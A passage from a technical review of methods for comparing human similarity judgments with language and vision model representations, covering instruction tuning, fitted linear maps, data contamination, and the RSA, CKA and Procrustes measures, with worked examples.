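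These percentages are relative to another embedding that went through the same extra step. ChatGPT-3.5 never saw the scenes, so some of its match with the brain must come from what the predictors extracted from the images. Any embedding that separates people from everything else can match a region that responds mainly to faces. The brain data support a broad similarity in how models and people group things, but provide little evidence about finer distinctions.

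Both models are now several generations old. Studdiford and colleagues tested a much wider range, 77 open-weight models with between 100 million and 42 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). They built an embedding from each model's 35,000 judgments on 128 objects. They then aligned it with the human embedding using Procrustes alignment, which rotates and rescales one set of points to fit another, and measured how much of the variance in the human embedding it explained.

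The strongest predictor of a good match was instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to respond to requests instead of only continuing a text. In a regression that included all the models' properties, it added 0.13 to the share of variance explained. Studdiford and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning brings a model's representations closer to human ones. But their evidence is models' answers to questions, and instruction tuning teaches models to answer questions. A model without it might have the same representations and use them less reliably. Consistent with this explanation, the match with people correlated at 0.68 with scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The researchers' check against held-out judgments guards against random answers but not against a consistent misreading of the question. Comparing a model's activations before and after instruction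 tuning would help to separate the two explanations.

The role of model size is less clear. Parameter count alone correlated at 0.45 with the match, but it explained nothing further once the regression included the other properties. Two of those properties were the widths of different parts of the network, and wider networks have more parameters. So the result means that width was a better guide than parameter count among these models, not that a small model would do as well as a large one.

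Two results make it harder to treat the scores as a measure of general ability. GPT-5.4 matched people less well than some open models with much lower benchmark scores. FastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector based on the words around it, did notably well for its size. Evidently, much of what people express in these triplets can be recovered from how nouns are used in text, without anything like a modern language model.

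### What vision models' activations predict

The main early result for vision models was that networks that were better at recognising objects did not have more human-like similarities. Muttenthaler and colleagues used the activations of a large collection of networks, including many trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, to predict 1.46 million human choices from THINGS. The evaluation was zero-shot, meaning that nothing was fitted to the human data. Accuracy on ImageNet correlated at only 0.10 with accuracy on the human choices. Neither a network's design nor its number of parameters made a consistent difference.

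The training objective and the training data affected how well a network matched people. Networks of the same design differed substantially depending on what they were trained to do. Those trained on images paired with text, or on very large and varied image collections, generally matched people better, although this pattern was clearer after fitting than before it. The same conclusions held for two other datasets, in which people had arranged images on a screen. However, the image-and-text models had similar scores even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, which led Muttenthaler and colleagues to doubt that scaling alone would close the gap. All the networks did better on triplets that depended on food or animals than on those that depended on sport or royalty.

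These averages don't show which parts of a network's representation resemble human concepts. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied 162 vision models using 12 photographs of each THINGS object. For each model, they computed the similarity of every pair of photographs and split the resulting table into 50 non-negative dimensions. They matched these dimensions one to one with those of every other model and measured how well each one recurred, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, where 1 would mean that a dimension reappears perfectly in all the other models.

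People could usually make sense of the more universal dimensions, the ones that recurred widely. Participants looked at the 64 photographs with the highest weights on a dimension and said whether they had anything in common. They saw nothing in common for 78% of the least universal dimensions but only 4% of the most universal ones, where they usually saw a shared kind of object. When Mahner and colleagues split each model's dimensions in half, the more universal half also predicted human choices better, getting 42% right compared with 37% for the other half (chance was 33%). Models whose dimensions were more universal on average tended to predict human choices more accurately, with a correlation of 0.76. Again, neither size nor ImageNet accuracy explained the differences between models.

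The 42% is still about a quarter of the way from chance to the human noise ceiling. Removing a universal dimension changed a model's similarity structure about as much as removing a dimension peculiar to that model, so the universal dimensions were no more important to the models. A typical vision network therefore seems to contain a human-like set of distinctions alongside many others that people would not recognise, and an unweighted similarity score counts both.

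### Fitting a linear map to human choices

If a network contains the right distinctions but weights them differently from people, a researcher can try to correct the weights. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this with a linear map, a matrix W that stretches, shrinks and mixes the directions in the activations. The new similarities are

S_ij = (W x_i) · (W x_j)

and the fitting procedure chooses W to minimise

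−(1/n) Σ_s log P(choice s) + λ‖W‖²

As in SPoSE, the first term rewards a good fit to the n human choices, but here the penalty is on large entries in W. The researchers fitted W on triplets of some objects and tested it on triplets of others, so memorising which objects go together could not produce a good test result.

Fitting helped a great deal. The image-and-text models and the network trained on the largest image collection reached 60% to 61.5%, about four-fifths of the way from chance to the ceiling. The maps also improved the match with the screen arrangements, which were not used in the fitting, so they had captured something general about human similarity. However, *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) reports that maps which brought representations closer to human judgments could make those representations less useful for other tasks.

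A strong penalty in this formula pushes W towards zero, which can make the fitted model worse than the original one. Avitan and Golan instead penalise the distance of W from a multiple of the identity matrix, which stretches all directions equally:

‖W‖² − (tr W)² / p

Here tr W is the sum of the diagonal entries and p is the number of units. For two units, a map that stretches both by 2 has a penalty of 8 − 16/2 = 0. One that stretches the first by 3 and the second by 1 has a penalty of 10 − 16/2 = 2. This penalty keeps a fit based on little data near the zero-shot model.

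A zero-shot score measures how far the model's similarities already agree with human ones. A fitted score measures how well someone could construct human-like similarities from the information in the model, given enough human data. The zero-shot score is the more direct measure of ontological match, but it can understate the match because one unit with a very large range can dominate every cosine, even if the rest of the layer is arranged much as people would arrange it. The fitted score can overstate the match because W is so large. For a layer with 2,048 units, W has 4.2 million entries, almost as many as there are choices in THINGS.

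The brain comparison by Du and colleagues shows how much this matters. ChatGPT-3.5's 60% came from comparing similarities without reweighting the dimensions. When the researchers fitted weights to predict activity at each point in the brain, ChatGPT-3.5 reached 90% of the human embedding's score, and Gemini's score nearly equalled the human one.

### Testing whether the best predictor is the right model

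Avitan and Golan asked whether fitted scores can identify the model that is really most like people. With human data, nobody knows the right answer. They therefore replaced the people with a model, so that the right answer was known, and checked whether the usual procedure found it. The test used 20 vision models and went as follows:

1. Fit a linear map for each model to the human choices in THINGS. Set its temperature so that its simulated choices are as variable as real ones, with the noise ceiling at 67.8%.
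2. Pick one model as the source. For each triplet in a new random set, draw one choice from the source's probabilities, as if a participant had answered.
3. Discard the fitted maps and fit all 20 models, including the source, to these synthetic choices from scratch.
4. Test every model on synthetic choices about images that it was not fitted on.
5. Count the run as a success if the source has the highest accuracy.

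Each of the 20 models served as the source 30 times, giving 600 runs for each amount of data. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time. The procedure identified the source in fewer than 20% of runs with a few thousand triplets for fitting, in fewer than half with 100,000 (a typical size for a small experiment), and in fewer than 80% even with 4.2 million.

The errors were systematic. The procedure often picked one model, a version of CLIP trained on images and text, when another model had produced the choices. Giving every model the same 500 features did not help, so the number of parameters in W did not explain the failures. With ten more candidates, the success rate levelled off near 70%. Even on the easier task of identifying whether the source had learned from labels, from images alone or from images with text, the procedure was right only 73.7% of the time.

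Better prediction can make models harder to tell apart. Suppose people choose entirely by kind of object, while one model represents kind and colour and another represents kind and size. Without fitting, the models make different mistakes, because the first pairs a red car with a red apple and the second pairs a car with a cow. Fitting to human choices makes the first ignore colour and the second ignore size. Both then predict people perfectly, but they also make the same choices as each other, so those choices can't be used to identify which model made them. Avitan and Golan's results fit this account. The models whose similarities changed most during fitting were the hardest to identify from choices they had generated. Restricting the map made models easier to identify but worse at predicting people.

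The test is demanding because every source had already been fitted to the same human data, so the procedure had to separate 20 models that had moved towards a common target. When the wrong model won, it may have beaten the source by only a tiny margin. But a researcher ranking fitted models against people faces the same narrow margins, with the added difficulty that the true source, a human mind, is not among the candidates. On the real human choices, several of the 20 models came close to the noise ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others. Fitted accuracy is therefore decent evidence that a model contains the information people use, but weak evidence that it organises that information more like people than another model does.

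Adding more random triplets would distinguish the models only slowly. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing stimuli on which the fitted models disagree. A triplet of photographs showing a red car, a red apple and a blue van would immediately separate the two models in the example, unless the maps had already erased the difference.

### Could a language model be copying the answers?

A language model might match people partly because its training data included the results of the experiments. Psychologists publish human ratings (norms) for thousands of words, and the THINGS embedding is also public. *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* (Trott, 2024) addresses the use of language models to extend such datasets. If a model has memorised the published ratings, its agreement with them is little evidence about its own concepts. *To model human linguistic prediction,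 make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) notes that language models can sometimes memorise a passage after seeing it a handful of times.

This worry hardly applies to the activations of a network trained only on photographs. For language models, the success of FastText suggests that a good score doesn't require copying, since a fixed vector for each word provides no way to look up memorized answers. The pattern of errors also suggests that models aren't simply copying. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words and found much less agreement on features tied to the senses and to movement. Psychologists have published norms for those features too, so a model that simply repeated published tables should not have had this weakness, though partial copying remains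 possible.

One way to check whether a model has stored the data is to ask for it directly. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) does this for psychological questionnaires, giving a model a questionnaire's name and an item number and measuring how closely its reply matches the real wording. For THINGS, a researcher could ask which objects have the highest weights on a numbered dimension. A correct list would show that the model had stored part of the embedding, though not that it used it when judging triplets. A model may also fail to recite something that still influences its answers, so a wrong list would not rule out copying. With commercial models, nobody outside the company can search the training text to find out. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends checking model ratings against reliable human data for each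 use.

New human judgments would give a stronger test if researchers collected them after the model's training ended and kept them offline. The judgments have to cover new objects, not just new triplets of the old ones, because a model that had stored an object's published weights could apply them to any triplet containing that object. The new objects also have to be as familiar and concrete as the old ones.

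Suppose a model then matches 60% of human choices on the THINGS objects and 52% on the new ones. It may have copied, or people may agree less about the new objects. Measuring a separate noise ceiling for each set would account for differences in human agreement. Running FastText on both sets would help check for other differences in difficulty. If FastText also dropped by eight points, the new objects would probably be harder, but if only the language model dropped, that would suggest copying.

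## Comparing similarity structure with RSA and CKA

A triplet covers only three items. With a dissimilarity matrix from people and an activation matrix from a model, a researcher can compare every pair of stimuli at once and reduce the result to one number. RSA does this with distances, CKA with inner products, and Procrustes alignment by rotating one set of points onto the other. The three methods are closely related despite their separate histories, and all three can give a system that makes only the broadest distinctions nearly as high a score as one that makes fine ones.

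### Representational similarity analysis

RSA has four steps:

1. Record the model's activations for the N stimuli.
2. Choose a measure of distance and compute it for every pair of stimuli, which gives the model's dissimilarity matrix.
3. List the entries above the diagonal of this matrix, and the matching entries of the human one. Each list has N(N − 1)/2 numbers.
4. Correlate the two lists.

The entries below the diagonal repeat those above it. The diagonal holds each stimulus's distance from itself, which is zero for both people and the model, so including it would add N entries that are guaranteed to match.

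The invented model A places dog at (0, 0), wolf at (0, 2), car at (6, 0) and truck at (6, 3). The Euclidean distances between these points compare with the human ratings as follows.

| Pair | Distance in model A | Rank | Human rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, wolf | 2.00 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| car, truck | 3.00 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| dog, car | 6.00 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| wolf, truck | 6.08 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| wolf, car | 6.32 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
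| dog, truck | 6.71 | 6 | 10 | 6 |

Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks. With m pairs, no ties, and d for the difference between a pair's two ranks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

The rank differences are 0, 0, 2, 1, 1 and 0, so Σd² is 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/210 = 0.83.

Pearson's correlation, which uses the values themselves, is higher, at 0.97, because both columns have a wide gap between the first two pairs and the other four, and that gap outweighs the differences in order. Spearman's correlation treats the step from 6.00 to 6.08 like the step from 3.00 to 6.00. This suits human ratings, where the difference between 7 and 8 may not mean the same as the difference between 2 and 3, but it also gives full weight to small differences in distance that may be noise.

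The choice of distance can matter more. Euclidean distance gives more influence to units that vary more, and in model A unit 1 varies more than unit 2. If the researcher first divides each unit's activations by their standard deviation so that both units count equally, car and truck are further apart than dog and car, and Spearman's correlation with people falls from 0.83 to 0.60. Cosine distance (1 minus the cosine), computed after subtracting the average stimulus, happens to leave the six pairs in the same order. Many RSA studies use correlation distance (1 minus the correlation between two stimuli's activations across units). It ignores how strongly a stimulus activates the layer overall, so noise can make two stimuli that barely activate the layer seem far apart.

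Researchers also have to decide what counts as one stimulus. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* averages all the sentences and pictures for a concept into one vector before computing distances, so 180 concepts give 16,110 pairs. Models matched brain regions more closely when the vectors drew on both text and images, which suggests that averaging removes some of what is specific to a single sentence or picture.

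### Ties and small samples

Suppose another model has a single unit, a "wheels detector" with activation 0 for dog and wolf and 1 for car and truck. This unit does not distinguish dogs from wolves. The model's dissimilarity matrix has two zeros and four ones, and its Spearman correlation with the human ratings is 0.83, the same as model A's to two decimal places.

This happens because of how Spearman correlation treats ties. Tied pairs share the average of the ranks they span, and the formula for tied data then rescales the result to allow for the narrower spread of ranks, so leaving pairs tied lowers a model's score only a little. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) introduces a variant, ρₐ, which is the average Spearman correlation over all the ways of breaking the ties. Under ρₐ, Model A keeps its 0.83 because it has no ties, while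 the wheels detector drops to 0.69.

With few stimuli, a rank correlation can also take only a limited set of values. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) gives the step between them as 12/(m(m² − 1)) for m pairs, which is 0.057 for the six pairs here. Model A scored 0.83, and the nearest other scores it could have had were 0.77 and 0.89. In that paper's comparison over five categories, four models had exactly the same value. With 128 objects, the steps are far too small to matter.

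### Linear CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. Let X and Y be two activation matrices with one row per stimulus, in the same order. The researcher first centres each matrix by subtracting every column's mean from that column. Linear CKA is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

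The formula compares both the columns and the similarities between stimuli. The matrix XXᵀ holds the inner product of every pair of rows. An inner product is large when two stimuli differ from the average stimulus in the same direction. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes the calculation as turning each system's matrix of inner products into a vector and taking the dot product of the two vectors. That dot product equals ‖YᵀX‖², and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

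Centring matters here for the same reason as in the triplet task. Without it, adding 1,000 to every activation in both systems would make almost any two systems score close to 1.

To compare the wheels detector with model A, the researcher starts from the centred data:

| Stimulus | Model A, unit 1 | Model A, unit 2 | Wheels detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | −3 | −1.25 | −0.5 |
| wolf | −3 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
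| car | 3 | −1.25 | 0.5 |
| truck | 3 | 1.75 | 0.5 |

The dot products of the detector's column with model A's two columns are 6 and 0.5, and their squares sum to 36.25. For model A, XᵀX has 36 and 6.75 on the diagonal and 3 off the diagonal, so its norm is √(1296 + 45.56 + 18) = 36.87. For the detector, YᵀY is 1. The score is 36.25/(36.87 × 1) = 0.98, even though model A separates dog from wolf and the detector does not.

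### What CKA ignores

Two kinds of change leave the score as it was. A rotation or reflection multiplies X by a matrix Q with QQᵀ = I, and then

(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

so every inner product between stimuli stays the same. Reordering the units is a special case. Multiplying all of X by a number a multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction by a², which cancels.

An arbitrary linear map A turns XXᵀ into XAAᵀXᵀ, which is generally different. If model A's unit 2 were ten times as large, the wheels detector's score would fall from 0.98 to 0.09. The next layer of a network could undo this change by dividing one set of weights by ten, so the two versions of model A could produce exactly the same behaviour.

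Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) searches for the most strongly correlated combinations of units in the two systems, so its score doesn't change when an invertible linear map is applied to either one. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure with this property gives every representation of full rank the same score when a layer has at least as many units as there are stimuli. In that case, an invertible linear map can turn nearly any arrangement of the stimuli into any other. With 128 objects and a layer of 4,096 units, such a measure could not distinguish a good match from a bad one.

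Kornblith and colleagues also tested the measures on a problem with a known answer. They trained ten image networks of the same design from different random starting points, then looked for the layer in one network most similar to each layer in another, which should be the one in the same position. Linear CKA found the correct layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and two versions of CCA 1.4% and 10.6%. But on transformers, the design behind today's language models, every measure passed, and one version of CCA was among the best. The experiment shows that CKA can detect the same computation in two networks of the same design, which is easier than detecting a human concept in a network.

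Klabunde and colleagues point out that ignoring rotation makes no sense if the axes themselves have a meaning, as in word vectors built on scales such as "bright" to "dark". The dimensions of the human SPoSE embedding also have meanings. RSA, CKA and Procrustes alignment can give identical scores to a model with one unit for *animal* and a model that spreads the same information over a thousand units.

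### Why the largest directions dominate

Each centred activation matrix has principal components, the perpendicular directions along which its stimuli vary most, second most and so on. Write λᵢ for the amount of variation along component i of X, and uᵢ for the pattern of the stimuli along it, scaled to length 1. With μⱼ and vⱼ for the same quantities in Y, Kornblith and colleagues show that

CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

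A match between a component of X and a component of Y is weighted by the product of their variances. If each component has a tenth of the variance of the largest component in its representation, their match gets a hundredth of the weight of a match between the two largest.

In model A, unit 2 is the only unit that distinguishes dog from wolf, and it accounts for 16% of the total variation. Unit 2 alone scores 0.22 against the full model A, while the wheels detector scores 0.98.

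Kornblith and colleagues found the same concentration in trained networks. They compared pairs of networks trained to sort images into ten classes to see which directions the networks shared. In the layer just before the output, which had 64 units, they shared about ten dimensions, as many as there were classes. The high scores in that layer therefore reflected agreement about the classes and gave little information about how either network arranged the images within a class.

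They defend this weighting by arguing that networks trained from different starting points tend to agree on their largest components, and that distances which depend on those components have proved useful in other tasks. This is a good reason when comparing two networks but a weaker one when comparing a network with people, because a language model's largest direction might separate common words from rare ones, a distinction few people would use to sort objects.

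### Putting human data into CKA

People have no activation matrix, so researchers need a substitute for Y. One option is an embedding, such as the one fitted to the THINGS judgments, which requires no change to the formula.

The other option is to use a table of human similarities directly. Kornblith and colleagues define CKA for any two similarity matrices K and L that come from kernels, which are functions that behave like inner products:

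CKA(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) tr(LHLH))

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and multiplying by H = I − 11ᵀ/N on both sides subtracts the row and column averages. If the human data are dissimilarities, a researcher can square them, centre the result in the same way and multiply by −½. This recovers the inner products as long as the ratings behave like distances between points.

In the example they don't, since people rated dog and truck further apart than any arrangement of points allows. The formula still produces a number, but that number is not guaranteed to lie between 0 and 1. Model A scores 0.98 against people if the researcher squares the ratings, and 0.99 if the researcher treats them as already squared. CKA also uses the diagonal, which RSA leaves out. No triplet includes the same object twice, so a table built from triplet choices contains no measurement of how similar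 a dog is to itself, and the researcher has to supply a value. Fitting an embedding first avoids both problems but makes the score depend on the fit.

The four-item data now give several scores for each model against people:

| Score against people | Model A | Wheels detector |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, Spearman | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| RSA, ρₐ | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| RSA, Pearson | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Linear CKA, squared ratings | 0.98 | 0.96 |

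Model A places dog and wolf closer together than car and truck, as people do, while the detector doesn't distinguish dog from wolf or car from truck. Only ρₐ clearly separates the two models.

### How RSA, CKA and Procrustes alignment are related

RSA grew up in neuroscience and CKA in machine learning, but Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that one version of RSA is identical to linear CKA. It uses squared Euclidean distances, subtracts row and column averages from each dissimilarity matrix, and compares the results by their cosine. The squared distance between stimuli i and j is

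D_ij = K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij

where K holds the inner products. The first term is constant along a row and the second along a column, so centring removes both. What remains is −2 times the centred inner products, and the −2 cancels in the cosine.

Most published RSA scores come from other versions of RSA, which can give very different results. Suppose two systems each represent three stimuli as points on a line, at −1, 1 and 0 in the first system and at 1, 1 and −2 in the second. The squared distances are 4, 1 and 1 in the first system and 0, 9 and 9 in the second. Linear CKA is 0, the cosine of the raw squared distances is 1/3, and their correlation is −1, whether Pearson's or Spearman's. Williams uses a three-point example of this kind to show that RSA with an uncentred cosine can give inflated scores, since that score never falls below 1/3 for three points in a plane. Williams leaves open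 whether RSA should always include centring.

CKA also has nonlinear versions. The most common one replaces the inner product with exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two stimuli and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With a small σ, only close neighbours count as similar. Using a small σ is one way to give more weight to the similarity between dog and wolf and less to the gap between animals and vehicles, but it requires more data. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between vision models was stable with 10,000 images, while the version with σ = 0.2 needed 30,000 and depended more on which images the researchers used.

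Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings Y as close as possible to X. If one matrix has fewer columns, the researcher adds columns of zeros. The smallest possible squared distance is

min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖YᵀX‖*

where ‖·‖* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values (the amounts by which it stretches space along its main directions). Dividing out the overall sizes gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

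‖YᵀX‖* / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

For the wheels detector and model A, this is 6.02/6.54 = 0.92. Its square, 0.85, is the share of model A's variance that the detector explains after the best rotation and rescaling. Studdiford and colleagues reported this kind of score for language models.

Like CKA, this measure ignores rotation and, after the division, overall scale. But CKA's numerator sums the squared singular values of YᵀX, while Procrustes alignment sums the singular values themselves. If the singular values are 10 and 1, the smaller one contributes 1% of the sum in CKA and 9% in Procrustes alignment. Small shared directions therefore count for more in Procrustes alignment, though large ones still dominate.

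Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) sort most measures into two families. Regression, CCA and Procrustes distance fit an explicit mapping between units, while RSA, CKA and normalised Bures similarity compare tables of similarities. The families are not fully separate, because a simple transformation converts Bures similarity into Procrustes distance.

### When scores and function come apart

Suppose that model A's truck moves upward, away from the other three points. Unit 1 still separates animals from vehicles perfectly, but the CKA between the original model and the altered copy falls from 1 towards 0.44. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) derives a general formula for this limit, which applies to any representation in which a group of stimuli moves off in one direction. The limit equals the CKA between the original representation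 and a single unit that detects only whether a stimulus belongs to the group that moved, because once the group is far enough away, its separation from the rest outweighs all other differences between stimuli. If only one of thousands of stimuli moves, the limit is close to zero.

Davari and colleagues confirmed this on a network trained to classify small images. They took the activations for 10,000 images and moved some of them in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA with the original activations quickly dropped to about 0, although a single linear classifier still labelled both versions with over 90% accuracy. They then retrained the network to keep its outputs while pushing the CKA between its layers towards a chosen target. They could make all the layers look alike, make them all look different, or draw a Christmas tree in the chart of scores between layers.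 Accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%, compared with 85.9% before retraining.

Nobody trains ordinary models this way, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that many applications may never meet the changes they describe. But they also cite work in which a few dominant images produced the high CKA between the later layers of large networks, so the problem can arise without anyone engineering it. A fall in the score may not be an error. If a model puts trucks far from everything else and people do not, its similarities are less human, whatever its accuracy. The more serious problem is that one stimulus among thousands can have so much influence. Rank-based RSA limits that influence, because with 128 objects, each appears in only 127 of the 8,128 pairs.

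The opposite failure also occurs. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt removed the smaller principal components from networks' activations. As Davari and colleagues describe the result, CKA hardly changed even when classifiers trained on the activations became much less accurate. This is expected, because CKA gives more weight to components with higher variance.

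Irrelevant activity can hide a perfect match. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, wanted to train networks that solved a task differently from a reference network, and considered penalising similarity between the two. They realised that a network could satisfy a CKA penalty by keeping the old solution and adding strong, irrelevant activity in other dimensions. If the shared solution has k dimensions and there are P stimuli, enough noise pushes CKA down to at most about √(k/P). With 10 shared dimensions and 1,000 stimuli, two networks with the same solution would score no more than 0.1. Linear regression from the noisy network to the clean one would still be perfect, because it can give the noise zero weight, and Qian and Pehlevan based their penalty on regression in that direction. (With only 20 stimuli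 the same bound is 0.71, a first sign that many units and few stimuli can inflate CKA.)

Their appendix draws a similar conclusion for RSA with an uncentred cosine, but it doesn't follow from their formula. Strong noise makes all pairs about equally distant, and the cosine then approaches the mean of the clean distances divided by their root mean square, which is 0.87 for model A's squared distances. So an uncentred cosine can give a high score to a system whose stimuli are all equally far apart. This supports centring more than it supports the appendix's claim.

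A language model might well arrange objects in a human-like way in a few dozen dimensions and use hundreds of others for grammar, spelling and word frequency. CKA would then be low, even though regression could recover the human dimensions. Zero-shot and fitted scores on triplets can differ similarly.

### Do the measures rank models differently?

When the goal is to find which of several models is most like people, their ranking matters more than their absolute scores. Ding and colleagues report that common measures give conflicting results even on basic questions, such as whether networks that differ only in their random starting points learn similar representations.

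Benchmarks show that no measure is best at everything. The ReSi benchmark covers 14 network designs, each trained ten times, and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) uses it to compare a new measure with 24 existing ones. One ReSi test checks whether pairs of networks with more similar representations also have more similar accuracy or outputs. How well a measure does depends heavily on the task. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) tests whether measures group models by family, and finds that those allowing less freedom in the alignment separate families better. The paper acknowledges that this test assumes families should separate, when models from different families may really have converged.

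These benchmarks compare networks with other networks. A measure scores higher for detecting differences between two models, even differences irrelevant to human concepts, so its rank on ReSi is weak evidence of how well it compares models with people.

Two recent works suggest that the choice of measure matters less than the disagreements between measures imply. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* applied RSA, linear CKA and Procrustes alignment to 27 representations, including audio models and simple spectral features, and all three measures ranked them alike. Much of that agreement came from the easy contrast between trained models and untrained controls. Among the trained models, CKA changed the order most. The paper also found that the agreement broke down when it varied the settings each method leaves open, such as the distance and correlation in RSA or the number of dimensions kept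 before Procrustes alignment. Similarly, in the four-item example, standardising the units changed model A's RSA score by 0.23, more than the 0.14 difference between using Spearman's and Pearson's correlations.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give a theoretical reason to expect loose and strict measures of similarity to agree. They prove that if two networks solve the same sufficiently hard task with no units to spare, and a linear map relates them at two successive layers, then their individual units must match up to order and scale. This is a good argument for networks near that ideal, but it does not apply to comparisons with human judgments, because large models have many units to spare, people and models have not learned the same task, and an embedding fitted to triplet choices is not a layer of any network.

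### Uncertainty over people and stimuli

Suppose one model scores 0.62 against people and another scores 0.58. The difference might vanish with different participants or different stimuli. Researchers often test only whether it depends on the participants, by computing each model's score separately for each participant and checking whether the difference is consistent.

Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that were equally good over 1,000 stimuli, then ran experiments on smaller random samples of those stimuli. In any one sample, one model did slightly better by chance. Tests that accounted only for variation between participants treated this chance difference as real. Adding participants made the problem worse because the difference was then measured more precisely. With 40 simulated participants, the tests wrongly found a difference between the models in up to 60% of experiments,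 when the intended rate was 5%.

Schütt and colleagues' solution is to bootstrap over both people and stimuli. A bootstrap imitates repeating the experiment by resampling the data with replacement many times and recomputing the score each time. When the same stimulus is drawn twice, they leave out the pair it forms with itself, which would otherwise count as perfect agreement.

Resampling people and stimuli together overstates the uncertainty. The true variance of a score has three parts:

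V = V_people + V_stimuli + V_noise

where the last part covers measurement noise and the ways in which particular people respond to particular stimuli. Resampling only people gives about V_people + V_noise, and resampling only stimuli gives about V_stimuli + V_noise. Resampling both gives V_people + V_stimuli + 3V_noise, so it counts the noise three times. Writing B for the three bootstrap estimates, the correction is

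V ≈ 2(B_people + B_stimuli) − B_both

If the true parts are 1, 4 and 1, the three bootstraps give 2, 5 and 8, and the formula gives 2 × (2 + 5) − 8 = 6, the correct total. In the simulations, the corrected method kept false positives below 5% and was not as overly conservative as the uncorrected one. It works best with at least 40 stimuli and overestimates the uncertainty with fewer.

Schütt and colleagues developed the method for brain recordings, where each participant usually responds to every stimulus. The same is true of ratings of a small set of items. The THINGS judgments differ because no participant made enough choices to fill in a dissimilarity matrix. A researcher could resample participants, refit the human embedding to their choices each time, and then resample objects, which is slow but not difficult. This would not reveal a confound shared by all the stimuli, because it would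 be present in every resampled set.

### Choosing a measure

RSA with a rank correlation suits human ratings, because only the order of the ratings is reliable. When some of the models produce ties, ρₐ is safer than Spearman's ρ. A researcher interested in fine distinctions should correlate only pairs within the same category, because differences between categories otherwise account for most of the score. CKA with a small σ serves a similar purpose if there are thousands of stimuli.

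Linear CKA is suited to testing whether two systems share their main directions of variation, provided that the human data are represented by a good embedding and no single stimulus dominates. Procrustes alignment gives more influence to directions with less variance. It is also better for mapping many models, because its distances obey the triangle inequality and, as Davari and colleagues note, CKA does not.

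Regression from the activations to the human embedding is better than any of these scores for testing whether a model contains the human dimensions among many others. When there are more units than stimuli, regression can fit any embedding, so only its accuracy on held-out stimuli is evidence that the model contains them.

Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and relating each result to the kind of similarity its measure captures. This helps only if researchers choose the layer, distance and correlation before they see the human data. Otherwise, each added measure gives them another chance of a high score. A crude baseline, such as the wheels detector, also helps. On the four-item data, model A's CKA with people is only 0.02 higher than the detector's, so the score alone is almost no evidence that model A shares any human distinction finer than animal versus vehicle.

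## How the choice of stimuli changes the result

On the six pairs of the four-item data, model A's distances and the human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83. Two of those pairs, dog with wolf and car with truck, lie within a category, and both people and the model place them closer together than any animal and vehicle. Without them, the comparison looks like this:

| Pair | Rank in model A | Rank for people |
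|---|---|---|
| dog, car | 1 | 3 |
| wolf, truck | 2 | 1 |
| wolf, car | 3 | 2 |
| dog, truck | 4 | 4 |

The squared rank differences still sum to 6, but with four pairs instead of six the correlation is 1 − 36/60 = 0.40. The model makes the same ordering mistakes as before. The two easy pairs had added no mistakes and had reduced the effect of the existing ones on the correlation. The wheels detector does even worse because it puts all four pairs at the same distance, which makes its Spearman correlation undefined and its ρₐ 0.

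Four pairs are too few for a reliable estimate, since the correlation can only take values 0.2 apart. But larger sets have the same imbalance. If 128 objects fall into eight categories of 16, only 960 of the 8,128 pairs lie within a category, so only about an eighth of the data reflects how a model separates objects in the same category, such as dogs and wolves.

### Mimicry and modulation

The choice of stimuli can also give two systems a high similarity score even though they use unrelated features. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues call this the mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022). They also describe a modulation effect, in which the score for the same two systems changes with the stimuli.

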